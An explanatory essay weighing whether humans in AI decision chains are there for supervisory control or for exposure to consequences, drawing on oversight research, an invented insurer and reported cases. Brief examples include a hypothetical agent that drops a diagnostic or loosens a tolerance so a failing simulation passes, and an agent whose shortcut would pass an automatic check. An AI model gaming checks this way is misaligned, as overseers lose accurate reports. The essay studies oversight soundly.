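# Should humans in AI decision chains be defined by exposure to consequences or by supervisory control?

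## Two ways to define the human's role

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about loans, diagnoses, insurance claims and other matters. They usually keep a person involved, commonly called the "human in the loop". A decision chain consists of the people, organisations and AI systems whose steps together produce a decision. There are rival accounts of what the person in the chain is for. One holds that the person is there to control the system by understanding it, catching its errors and stopping it when necessary. The other holds that the person is there to bear the consequences of errors, since someone has to and a machine does not.

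In an invented example, an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month. Its model recommends paying or denying each one, and 1% of the recommendations, 100 a month, are wrong. A reviewer (the person who approves, changes or rejects what the AI system produces) signs every one. If she works 160 hours a month and does nothing else, she has a little under a minute per claim. If she approves every recommendation without reading it, she is still right 99% of the time. This raises the question of what the insurer is paying her to do.

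Under the control definition, she is there to find the 100. Her work is supervisory control, which means directing an automated process by planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, without doing the task herself. This is roughly the official view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and the European Union's AI Act asks for much the same abilities. The paper's definition does not include what the overseer stands to lose.

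Exposure to consequences means standing to lose money, a job, a licence, liberty or reputation, or to be harmed, if the decision is wrong. On this view, somebody should be exposed in this way when one of the 100 gets through. Because the model loses nothing, the insurer needs a person.

These answers lead to different advice. Suppose the insurer buys a better model and errors fall to ten a month. The control case for the reviewer gets weaker, and at some point she will introduce more mistakes than she removes. The exposure case hardly changes, since ten people a month still suffer a wrong decision and someone should still face consequences for it. Officials tend to conflate the two. When the Singaporean politician Sylvia Lim asked how the government would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for AI agents, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) pointed to guidance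 that organisations should require human review before any high-stakes or irreversible action. Review may produce accountability, but only if reviewers face consequences for doing it badly.

### In, on and over the loop

A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when needed. A person over the loop sets goals and limits in advance.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If she is in the loop, no decision is made; if she is on the loop, the decision takes effect anyway, though she can redirect the process. The insurer could therefore move its reviewer from in the loop to on the loop by changing one setting, so that unsigned recommendations take effect after two days. The claims director who forbids the model to deny any claim above a certain sum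 is over the loop. Baum and Laux call this kind of control anticipatory because it shapes which decisions are possible without intervening in individual decisions.

Writers use "in", "on" and "over" the loop inconsistently, and Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, blame this for confusion about what kind of oversight people intend. Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) uses "over" and "on" as synonyms in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count many people "on the loop" as "in the loop". A person can also be in one loop but outside another. A British defence ethics card, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, gives the example of a pilot who launches an air-to-air missile that then finds its target with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop for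 the launch but not for the guidance. Likewise, the insurer's reviewer is in the loop for each claim but not for the choice of model.

All these prepositions describe a position in relation to control. According to the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), "in the loop" began as an engineering term for a person who could halt the system. The terms don't indicate whether a person is exposed to the consequences, and they indicate little about real control, since Baum and Laux count anyone who must sign off as in the loop, however routine the sign-off is.

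### What a person can stand to lose

The word "responsibility", which most people would use here, covers too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists accountability, liability and blameworthiness among the notions that overlap with it. Those three and answerability need separating.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Answerability requires only being open to a fair demand to explain and justify one's conduct, whether or not one is to blame. The American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who asks a financial adviser for the reasons behind a refusal. If the applicant finds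 the reasons poor and goes to the adviser's supervisor or a regulator, answerability becomes accountability. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or undergo a penalty. Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame, which usually requires some control and some knowledge.

Suppose the model wrongly recommends denying a claim for a broken wrist, and the reviewer signs off on the denial. The insurer still owes the money, regardless of what anyone knew (liability). The claimant can fairly ask the reviewer why she denied the claim (answerability). The reviewer's manager can question her and cut her bonus (accountability). Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she could have spotted the error in under a minute. A person can also owe something without deserving blame. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they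 design even when they are not to blame for the harm.

Exposure comes in several kinds:

- Financial: damages, a fine, a lost bonus.
- Professional: losing a job or a licence.
- Criminal: prosecution and prison. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, recounts a crash in April 2024 in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist. Police arrested the driver, who had been looking at a phone, on charges of vehicular homicide.
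- Reputational: losing the trust of colleagues, clients or the public.
- Being harmed oneself, as a driver or a pilot may be.

When an insurance claim is for treatment, the decision can physically harm the claimant but not the insurer's reviewer. This is a problem for defining the human's role by exposure alone, because the most exposed person in the chain is often the decision subject (the person the decision is about), who controls nothing. The exposure account therefore has to count only losses that fall on someone because of the part they played in making the decision.

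### Control and exposure vary separately

| | Exposed to consequences | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Has control | A surgeon who can reject an AI system's plan and may lose a licence if the operation goes wrong | An anonymous contractor who can block decisions and whom nobody can trace afterwards |
| Lacks control | A signatory with seconds per case, whose name is on every decision | A call-centre worker who reads the outcome to the claimant from a screen |

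The two accounts agree about the surgeon and the call-centre worker but disagree about the contractor and the signatory. If the human is there to exercise control, a contractor who is good at spotting errors is adequate and the signatory is useless. If the human is there to be exposed to consequences, the signatory is preferable because, unlike the contractor, they have something to lose. I suspect most people would find both arrangements unsatisfactory, which is some reason to think that neither account is complete.

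 A reader who dislikes both has to say what combination of control and exposure would be enough.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Cigna, an American health insurer, reportedly let its physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*. At that pace, the invented reviewer would finish her month's 10,000 claims in three hours and twenty minutes. Such physicians formally have full authority. But Crootof and colleagues think a person may legitimately bear responsibility for a final decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it, and 1.2 seconds is too little time, even if the other conditions are met. A physician's signature exposes her to consequences only if a patient, employer, regulator or court can use it.

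### The sentence attributed to IBM

The best-known statement of the exposure account is a page supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. It reads "a computer can never be held accountable", followed by "therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

The page may well be genuine, but the evidence for it is one person's account and a picture. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traced the image to a Twitter post from February 2017. Someone had found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the corporate collection several times without finding it, which proves little, since branch offices commonly produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website nonetheless prints the sentence above Bonderud's article and credits it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

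Whoever wrote the argument, it is missing a step. "Nobody can hold a computer accountable" implies that a computer must not make management decisions only if whatever makes such a decision must itself be accountable. A weaker premise would require only that an accountable person or company answer for each decision, which would still allow a computer to make it. Lifts are an example. *AI and Moral Responsibility* describes how human operators once worked the doors and the lever, and how, after automation, liability for accidents passed to the manufacturer, the building's owner or the passenger.

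Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* disputes the sentence on different grounds. He takes "accountable" to mean "socially punishable", and argues that punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behaviour. Engineers can watch a computer constantly and rewrite it when it errs, which nobody may do to an employee. This is a good reply to anyone who wants accountability only to reduce errors, but it is less useful to a claimant who wants someone to give reasons. The argument also relies on exposure more than it first appears to, because Masley expects companies to fix their cars when bad publicity costs them money. Somebody in the chain must therefore still stand to lose something, though it need not be the machine or the person beside it.

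### Other reasons to keep a person

Control and exposure do not exhaust the possibilities. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they put a human in the loop, and say the list is not complete. Applied to the insurer, they look like this:

| Role | What the reviewer would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Change wrong recommendations, adapt a general rule to an unusual claimant, offset bias |
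| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it malfunctions |
| Justificatory | Give claimants reasons for the outcome |
| Dignitary | Make sure that a person judges a person |
| Accountability | Carry the liability or censure |
| Stand-in | Show that the insurer has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep her job |
| Interface | Enter information and pass on results |

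The corrective and resilience roles fit the definition based on control, and the accountability role fits the one based on exposure. The other six fit neither well. The nine roles also require different things of the reviewer. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she needs insight into how the system reached it, but no power to alter it. To serve as what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame, she may need only to be present.

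Some evidence suggests that humans perform the corrective role poorly. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and garnish their wages with no human involved, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due to review alone, but a 44% error rate with a reviewer present hardly suggests effective supervision. For the justificatory role, Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI had contributed to it. That gives an organisation a motive to display a human whether or not she can explain the decision.

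People can also present one role as another. Professionals who want to protect their jobs will tend to say that they catch errors, and sometimes they do. But if the aim is accuracy, a better model might achieve it at a lower cost than a reviewer, and a legislator who has been told only about accuracy cannot openly weigh whether to protect the jobs.

*Metis AI* (2026) objects instead to having a person check a machine's finished work. It argues that in tasks that depend on relationships and the interpretation of norms, a reviewer can tell whether a recommendation is appropriate only by making the whole judgement again. In those tasks, the human should decide and be accountable, with AI supplying analysis and drafts. Routine claims probably do not need this, but a disputed claim from a bereaved family might.

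Baum and Laux distinguish what people in decision chains do from what they should be there for. They use "in the loop" to describe a person's causal position, and "human oversight", in the legal sense, for a standard that a person in that position may fail to meet. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, finds a similar ambiguity in "accountability", which can name a virtue that officials ought to have or an arrangement through which a forum can call them to account. Treating a description as approval has practical effects. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, organisations have an incentive to claim a human in the loop without giving further details.

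Reviewers often absorb blame and often miss errors, but neither fact settles whether their purpose should be to absorb blame or to catch errors. The facts do limit which justifications an organisation can honestly give. The insurer's reviewer spends under a minute on each claim. If she catches almost no errors at that pace, the insurer cannot justify her role as a way to catch them. Nor can it justify her role by what she stands to lose if nobody ever traces a wrong denial back to her.

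## What a supervisor does and why supervisors miss errors

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the work of overseeing automated machinery into separate functions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives his list as five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan's *Automation* lists six, because it separates diagnosing a problem from intervening to fix it.

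At the invented insurer, these functions fall to different people. The claims director plans when she decides which claims the model may handle and what counts as adequate evidence of an injury. Engineers teach the model by loading the policy terms and setting its thresholds. The reviewer monitors the recommendations and intervenes when she changes one. To learn, somebody would have to trace the wrongly denied wrist fracture claim to its cause, perhaps a hospital form that the model misreads, and fix it. A reviewer with 10,000 claims to clear has no time for that. If her corrections change only the individual claims, the model will make the same error next month.

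So the person who signs each claim does at most two of the five jobs, and Baum and colleagues consider monitoring the hardest to do well over time. They add that automation itself limits monitoring, since close watching uses up the effort the machine was supposed to save. A reviewer who worked out every claim from scratch would avoid the problem, but she would be redoing the task instead of supervising it.

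### Meaningful human control

Sheridan's list covers what supervisors do, but not when doing it amounts to control. The best-known answer comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments endorsed "meaningful human control" without saying what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted a philosophical theory of free will to set out two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

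Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would have been different if those reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It failed to track because it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The insurer's model might likewise deny fraudulent wrist claims correctly for months only because they all come from one clinic. Counting errors on past claims would not reveal this, so the insurer would have to give the model a genuine claim from the same clinic and see whether the recommendation changes.

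Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly blame them, or react in other ways, for what the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody means any harm, but the condition fails because no one person understands both things. At the insurer, the engineers may know that the model misreads handwritten notes but consider denials the reviewer's responsibility, while the reviewer knows that her name is on the denials but has never heard about the misreadings.

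The leading theory of control therefore already includes a small part of the exposure account. Tracing requires somebody to recognise that others may blame them, but they need not stand to lose anything.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends. If an insurer wants to wear claimants down, its model does so, and a director understands both the model and the anger it will cause, then both of their conditions hold. Neither condition requires a person to be beside the machine at the moment of decision. Presence is not enough for control either, and they cite an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about people who must supervise systems that run at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

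### Gates, switches and the conditions for oversight

Baum and Laux call the role of a person in the loop constitutive, because every decision must pass through that person, and the role of a person on the loop corrective, because that person can divert the process. An older scale of automation puts these roles at adjacent levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level six, the human has a limited time to veto it. The computer gains only a little authority between the two levels, but the human's silence blocks the action at level five and allows it at level six.

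Baum and Laux's more surprising claim is that an overseer must stand outside the process, prepared to monitor it and able to step in. A reviewer who must sign every claim is part of the process, and signing more claims without judging them does not make her an overseer. One person can hold both roles, as the insurer's reviewer does, but then she is checking a process that includes her own work. Baum and Laux suggest having somebody independent examine patterns across many decisions. They also suggest designing the system to show the reviewer where her judgement departs from an outside benchmark.

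*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives from that four conditions a person must meet for oversight to work.

| Condition | What the insurer's reviewer needs | How she could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her rejection changes the outcome | Her objection goes into a queue that nobody reads |
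| Knowledge ("epistemic access") | She can tell that a claim is wrong and what would fix it | She sees a score but not the medical file |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and follow it through | She is exhausted, or the work is too dull for anyone to attend to |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent wrong decisions | She wants only to clear her queue |

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

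If this is right, much of what prevents a reviewer from catching errors also removes the grounds for blaming her for missing them. An insurer could not consistently claim both that she never had a real chance to spot the mistake and that it was her fault. It could still make her liable, since liability does not depend on blame. Overseers seem to feel this connection. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how people feel, which may not match how much blame they deserve.

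### Loss of vigilance

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, and then ask those operators to watch for the automation's failures. She drew on earlier experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also get out of practice at the task they must take over in an emergency. Baum and Laux conclude from Bainbridge's work that turning a gate into a switch may make oversight harder, because the person must stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part.

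At the insurer, this problem gets worse as the model improves. With 100 errors spread over 160 hours, the reviewer meets one about every 96 minutes. If a better model makes only ten errors a month, she meets one every 16 hours, or every two working days. Bainbridge's half hour doesn't apply directly, because the reviewer handles a new claim every minute instead of watching a still display. But her careful checking would still turn up no errors for about two days at a time.

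Workshops with people who might do such work suggest that they notice the problem quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. Because the workshops were meant to improve interface design, they are evidence about the experience of overseeing, not about how many grading errors people catch.

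### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, and it can affect even an alert reviewer. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit develops into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The insurer's reviewer sees 99 right recommendations for every wrong one, so she may come to see checking as a waste of time.

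Seeing the machine's answer also changes how people read the evidence. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant will tend to notice the facts that fit it. Having people form their own view before they see the system's output seems to reduce this effect, but people like such systems less, and it gives up some of the time that automation saved. Training reviewers on examples of the system's errors can also help. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on remedies as mixed, and they cite studies in which human operators did detect automated errors.

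Baum and Laux raise the possibility that a doctor who works for years with a system that predicts which intensive-care patients will deteriorate may come to see patients in the system's terms. When she overrides it, she still relies on a sense of danger that the system helped to form. She is then no longer a fully independent check on the system, even though she is attentive and willing to disagree with it.

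People also sometimes trust the system too little and override correct outputs. At the insurer, a reviewer who has learned to be suspicious will reject some good recommendations along with the bad ones.

### Too little time

Journalists uncovered two cases in which reviewers spent much less than a minute on each decision. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software involved matches billing codes for common, low-cost procedures, doesn't use AI, and runs after treatment, so nobody is refused care because of it.

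Cigna's reply has some merit, because comparing two codes takes a second and a fast check of an easy question may be accurate. But if the question needs no medical judgement, it is unclear what a doctor's signature adds.

"Lavender" (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said that its systems were tools for cross-referencing intelligence and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The army could have had this rule even if officers often did not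 follow it.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green had warned about such arrangements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policy documents. He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though most of the evidence suggests they cannot, and that requiring oversight helps agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability for the harm. Sterz and colleagues report that critics would instead have institutions show that people can oversee a given system before relying on them to do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), but they share the worry that a poor design creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means.

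The best recent measurements of declining review come from software development, because programmers leave a record of who read what. A programmer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before the change is accepted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI use. The rate was typically lower for those with detectable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from their early 2024 level, both for code with traces of AI and for code without.

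Review is even scarcer in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors with little standing in a project got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even its core members did. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing. Humans who take part are often giving an agent instructions rather than evaluating the change themselves. Counting every recorded review as human oversight would therefore overstate how much oversight takes place. These figures don't measure how many errors got through.

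### Harmless steps that add up

An AI agent is hard to supervise, even for a reviewer with plenty of time, because it pursues a goal through many actions. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, books meetings and declines minor requests, dozens of times an hour. If she has to approve every action, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only reads a monthly summary, she will notice a harmful pattern only after the damage is done.

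Suppose the insurer uses an agent to correspond with claimants, and the agent asks for one more document whenever a claimant's file is slightly incomplete. A reviewer who checks the requests one at a time will find each reasonable and have nothing to reject, but after five requests, some claimants with valid claims give up. Baum and colleagues distinguish a reason close to the action, such as completing this file, from more distant ones, such as paying people what the policy owes them. An agent can follow the close reason perfectly and still fail to serve the distant one. The main remedy Baum and colleagues propose is to set limits in advance.

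Checking only an agent's output can miss errors in its method. Passi and Singh describe one such error in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks by methods that other scientists would accept. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck that fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have passed an automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

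A researcher there also described an error that leaves even less trace. One programming language numbers the frames of a video from zero and another from one. If an agent moves data between them carelessly, every label ends up on the wrong frame, but the program runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible. The researcher guarded against this by plotting a few signals whose correct shape he knew. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

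Passi and Singh name four components of effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over how it works, and timely intervention. They think companies that build agents favour intervention because a pause button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Raw records can be too long to serve as that account. In one example they cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a single trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

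The fieldwork describes a few cases in detail, so it cannot show how often agents fail like this or how often people notice. It also supports human review, because an expert with time, a record of the work and a clear idea of the proper method found an error that a check of the output had missed. Few reviewers in the position of Cigna's have any of these.

### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

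A deeper objection to supervision is that once the system is more accurate than the person, even a rested and attentive supervisor adds little and may do harm. Better working conditions might prevent all the failures described above, but they would not answer this objection.

The standard evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to beat that benchmark when the human was better than the AI and to fall short of it when the AI was better. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, and the gains in tasks that involved creating something. *Humanwashing* infers that improving a model may worsen the combination's results. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the models were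 much weaker than today's. The benchmark is also demanding, since the combinations did on average beat humans working alone.

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its results. If the insurer's reviewer catches half of the model's 100 errors, she removes 50 mistakes, but she also looks at 9,900 correct recommendations, and every one that she wrongly overturns is a new mistake. She reduces the total number of mistakes only if she overturns fewer than about one in 200 of the correct recommendations. If the model makes only ten errors and she still catches half, she must overturn fewer than about one in 2,000, and hardly anyone is consistent enough to do that.

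The largest recent study of what happens when human review recedes also seems, at first, to support the objection. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer with AI, and ten months later the company had roughly reached it. Human review did not keep up:

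| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed, or "reverted", fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. So the company reduced human review considerably, and these measures detected no sudden drop in quality. This is evidence against the view that each human reading prevents many serious errors.

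The human reviews may still have been useful. Automated review expanded as human review shrank, and it may have caught what people would have caught. The changes that went without a human reader were not chosen at random, so they may have been the safest ones. Someone also has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, against 1.8-fold for all changes, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced.

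The company's reviewers did scrutinize AI's work. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with an AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments.

In any case, the insurer should be cautious about applying the result to claims. Developers often discover faulty code when a program breaks, and they can then undo the change. But a wrong denial looks the same as a right one in the insurer's records unless the claimant appeals.

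One reply in defense of supervision is that a model that beats the reviewer on average may do much worse on an unusual kind of claim, and that some errors do more harm than others. Catching one wrongful refusal of surgery may outweigh many mistakes over taxi receipts. But people perform worst when they watch for rare events, so this reply supports sending selected cases to a person rather than having her watch everything. Suppose the insurer could pick out 500 doubtful claims containing 60 of the 100 errors. The reviewer would have about 19 minutes for each claim. If she still caught half of the errors, she would correct more errors than she introduced as long as she overturned fewer than about one in 15 of the correct recommendations she reviewed. Nobody would check the claims containing the other 40 errors.

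Sterz and colleagues describe a method of this kind that has worked on some tasks. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it automatically; otherwise a person chooses from the set. Accuracy was higher when people had to choose from the set than when they could give any answer.

Gaube and colleagues offer another way to limit the objection by distinguishing three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and reaching a joint performance better than either party's alone. The meta-analysis shows that people often miss the third. A supervisor who adds nothing when the system works normally may still be useful if it stops working or starts denying every claim, provided that she has kept in practice, which was Bainbridge's concern.

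Another reply is that measuring accuracy requires a right answer. If the insurer measures its model against what its staff paid in the past, 99% accuracy means 99% agreement with past practice, including any unfairness in it. An accuracy score cannot determine whether an exclusion for "experimental" treatment should cover a drug that regulators approved last month. Sterz and colleagues list better handling of ethical questions and unusual cases among people's hopes for human oversight, but a reviewer with a minute per claim is badly placed to settle such questions. The director who plans the system can set one rule for everyone and leave the cases she did not foresee to someone with time to think.

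The last reply doesn't depend on the reviewer being good at spotting errors. A system that tracks its owner's reasons perfectly will also carry out the owner's bad ones. An insurer that wants to deny valid claims through human reviewers needs their cooperation, and some of them may refuse or tell a regulator. A fully automatic process removes that obstacle, however accurate it is. The studies above did not measure such refusals, so the reply rests on an argument about safeguards, not on a known rate. For this safeguard to work, the reviewer must understand what she is signing, and her refusal must stop the denial rather than pass it to a colleague who will sign. She must also be in a position to refuse, which depends on how the insurer pays and penalises her.

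## What exposure to consequences is meant to achieve

A reviewer, unlike the model, has a job to lose, so she has a reason to care how the decision turns out even if she is worse than the model at judging claims. The case for defining her role by exposure to consequences relies less on her skill than on this reason to care.

People usually call exposure to consequences "skin in the game". *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe*, a September 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that "AI has no skin in the game". A doctor can lose a licence and an executive who commits fraud can go to prison, but an algorithm has no career, reputation or conscience. Marwala concludes that responsibility must remain with "people and institutions". Including institutions matters because an institution can stand to lose a great deal without assigning anyone to work alongside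 the AI.

*The Knowledge Horizon*, a self-published paper by Phan (2026), gives a fuller version of the argument. An engineer who stamps a structural design risks her certification and livelihood, and Phan thinks this makes her careful in a way that rules cannot. A doctor avoids even kinds of negligence she has never come across, because she expects to suffer for those too. A rule or a test covers only the errors somebody anticipated.

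DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, also stresses the effect of exposure to consequences before someone acts. He imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that shows the physics has gone wrong. A scientist tempted to do the same would know that she might face consequences. When the agent does it, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

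### Four jobs for exposure

Someone who insists that a person must bear the consequences may want any of four things, not all of which require a person to be involved when the decision is made.

Phan and DeBardeleben intend exposure to consequences to make people careful. A solvent organisation that pays for its model's errors already has a reason to test the model and switch it off when it fails. Phan replies that large companies treat penalties as a running cost. He cites a 2020 analysis of American corporate crime by Lund and Sarin, in which repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their assets. Share prices usually recovered quickly, and senior executives rarely faced prosecution. Phan therefore wants humans "in the loop" and not merely "on the hook".

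His evidence suggests that penalties on companies are too small or miss the people in charge. That supports larger fines, or prosecuting executives, at least as well as it supports exposing a reviewer to consequences. Fear is useful only to someone who can act on it. The insurer's reviewer has under a minute per claim, while the claims director can postpone the model's launch. Still, only a person who sees the individual claim can be cautious when something unusual comes up that nobody planned for, so Phan has a reason to want an exposed person near the decision if that person has time to think.

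Compensating victims takes money, and the reviewer has little. If the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for surgery, the patient needs the insurer's funds. She may not need anyone to be at fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault schemes that pay people harmed by AI agents without establishing who was to blame. A bond backing an autonomous system also pays the victim. Phan objects that such a system is "merely pre-funded for the damage it causes", and he is right that the bond may not make anyone careful.

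Exposure can also remove bad decision-makers. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) gives the example of a bad driver who eventually crashes and stops endangering others, whether or not the danger made him careful. An insurer can remove a bad model even if no human makes decisions alongside it. But a model that wrongly denies claims saves the insurer money, so the insurer will remove it only if customers, courts or regulators make it expensive to keep.

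The remaining purpose is to give people who were harmed someone who must answer to them. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability much as Bovens does, and finds that in too many cases people cannot even question today's AI systems. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly argues that a record of who decided is not enough unless the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. It compares such records to the signatures of surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges.

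The comparison is too generous to the insurer's reviewer, who signs for work she has hardly looked at. A claimant with a broken wrist would be helped more by an appeals officer who reopens the file, gives reasons and can order payment, even though that officer had no part in the denial. This job needs a human, but she can come in after the decision. Stanford Law School observes that each disputed decision may need individual examination even when an organisation produced the decisions in bulk, so employing her will be expensive.

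### Gains kept and losses passed on

Taleb and Sandis's main argument concerns an agent who takes a share of the gains and gives nothing back after a loss. The remedy they favour comes from Hammurabi's code, which is about 3,800 years old. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was to be put to death. The builder knows better than any inspector where he cut corners, and the foundation is the best place to hide defects. The penalty gives him a reason not to cut corners even where an inspector wouldn't notice. Taleb and Sandis accept that the penalty can be financial instead of death.

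They model an agent whose pay stops at the first bad period. Over a long run, the agent's expected total pay is roughly

γ × E⁺ × F⁺ / (1 − F⁺)

Here γ is the agent's share of the gains, E⁺ is the average gain in a good period and F⁺ is the probability that a period is good. The fraction at the end is the expected number of good periods before the first bad one. The formula does not include the size of the loss, so the agent profits from making losses rarer even if they become far larger.

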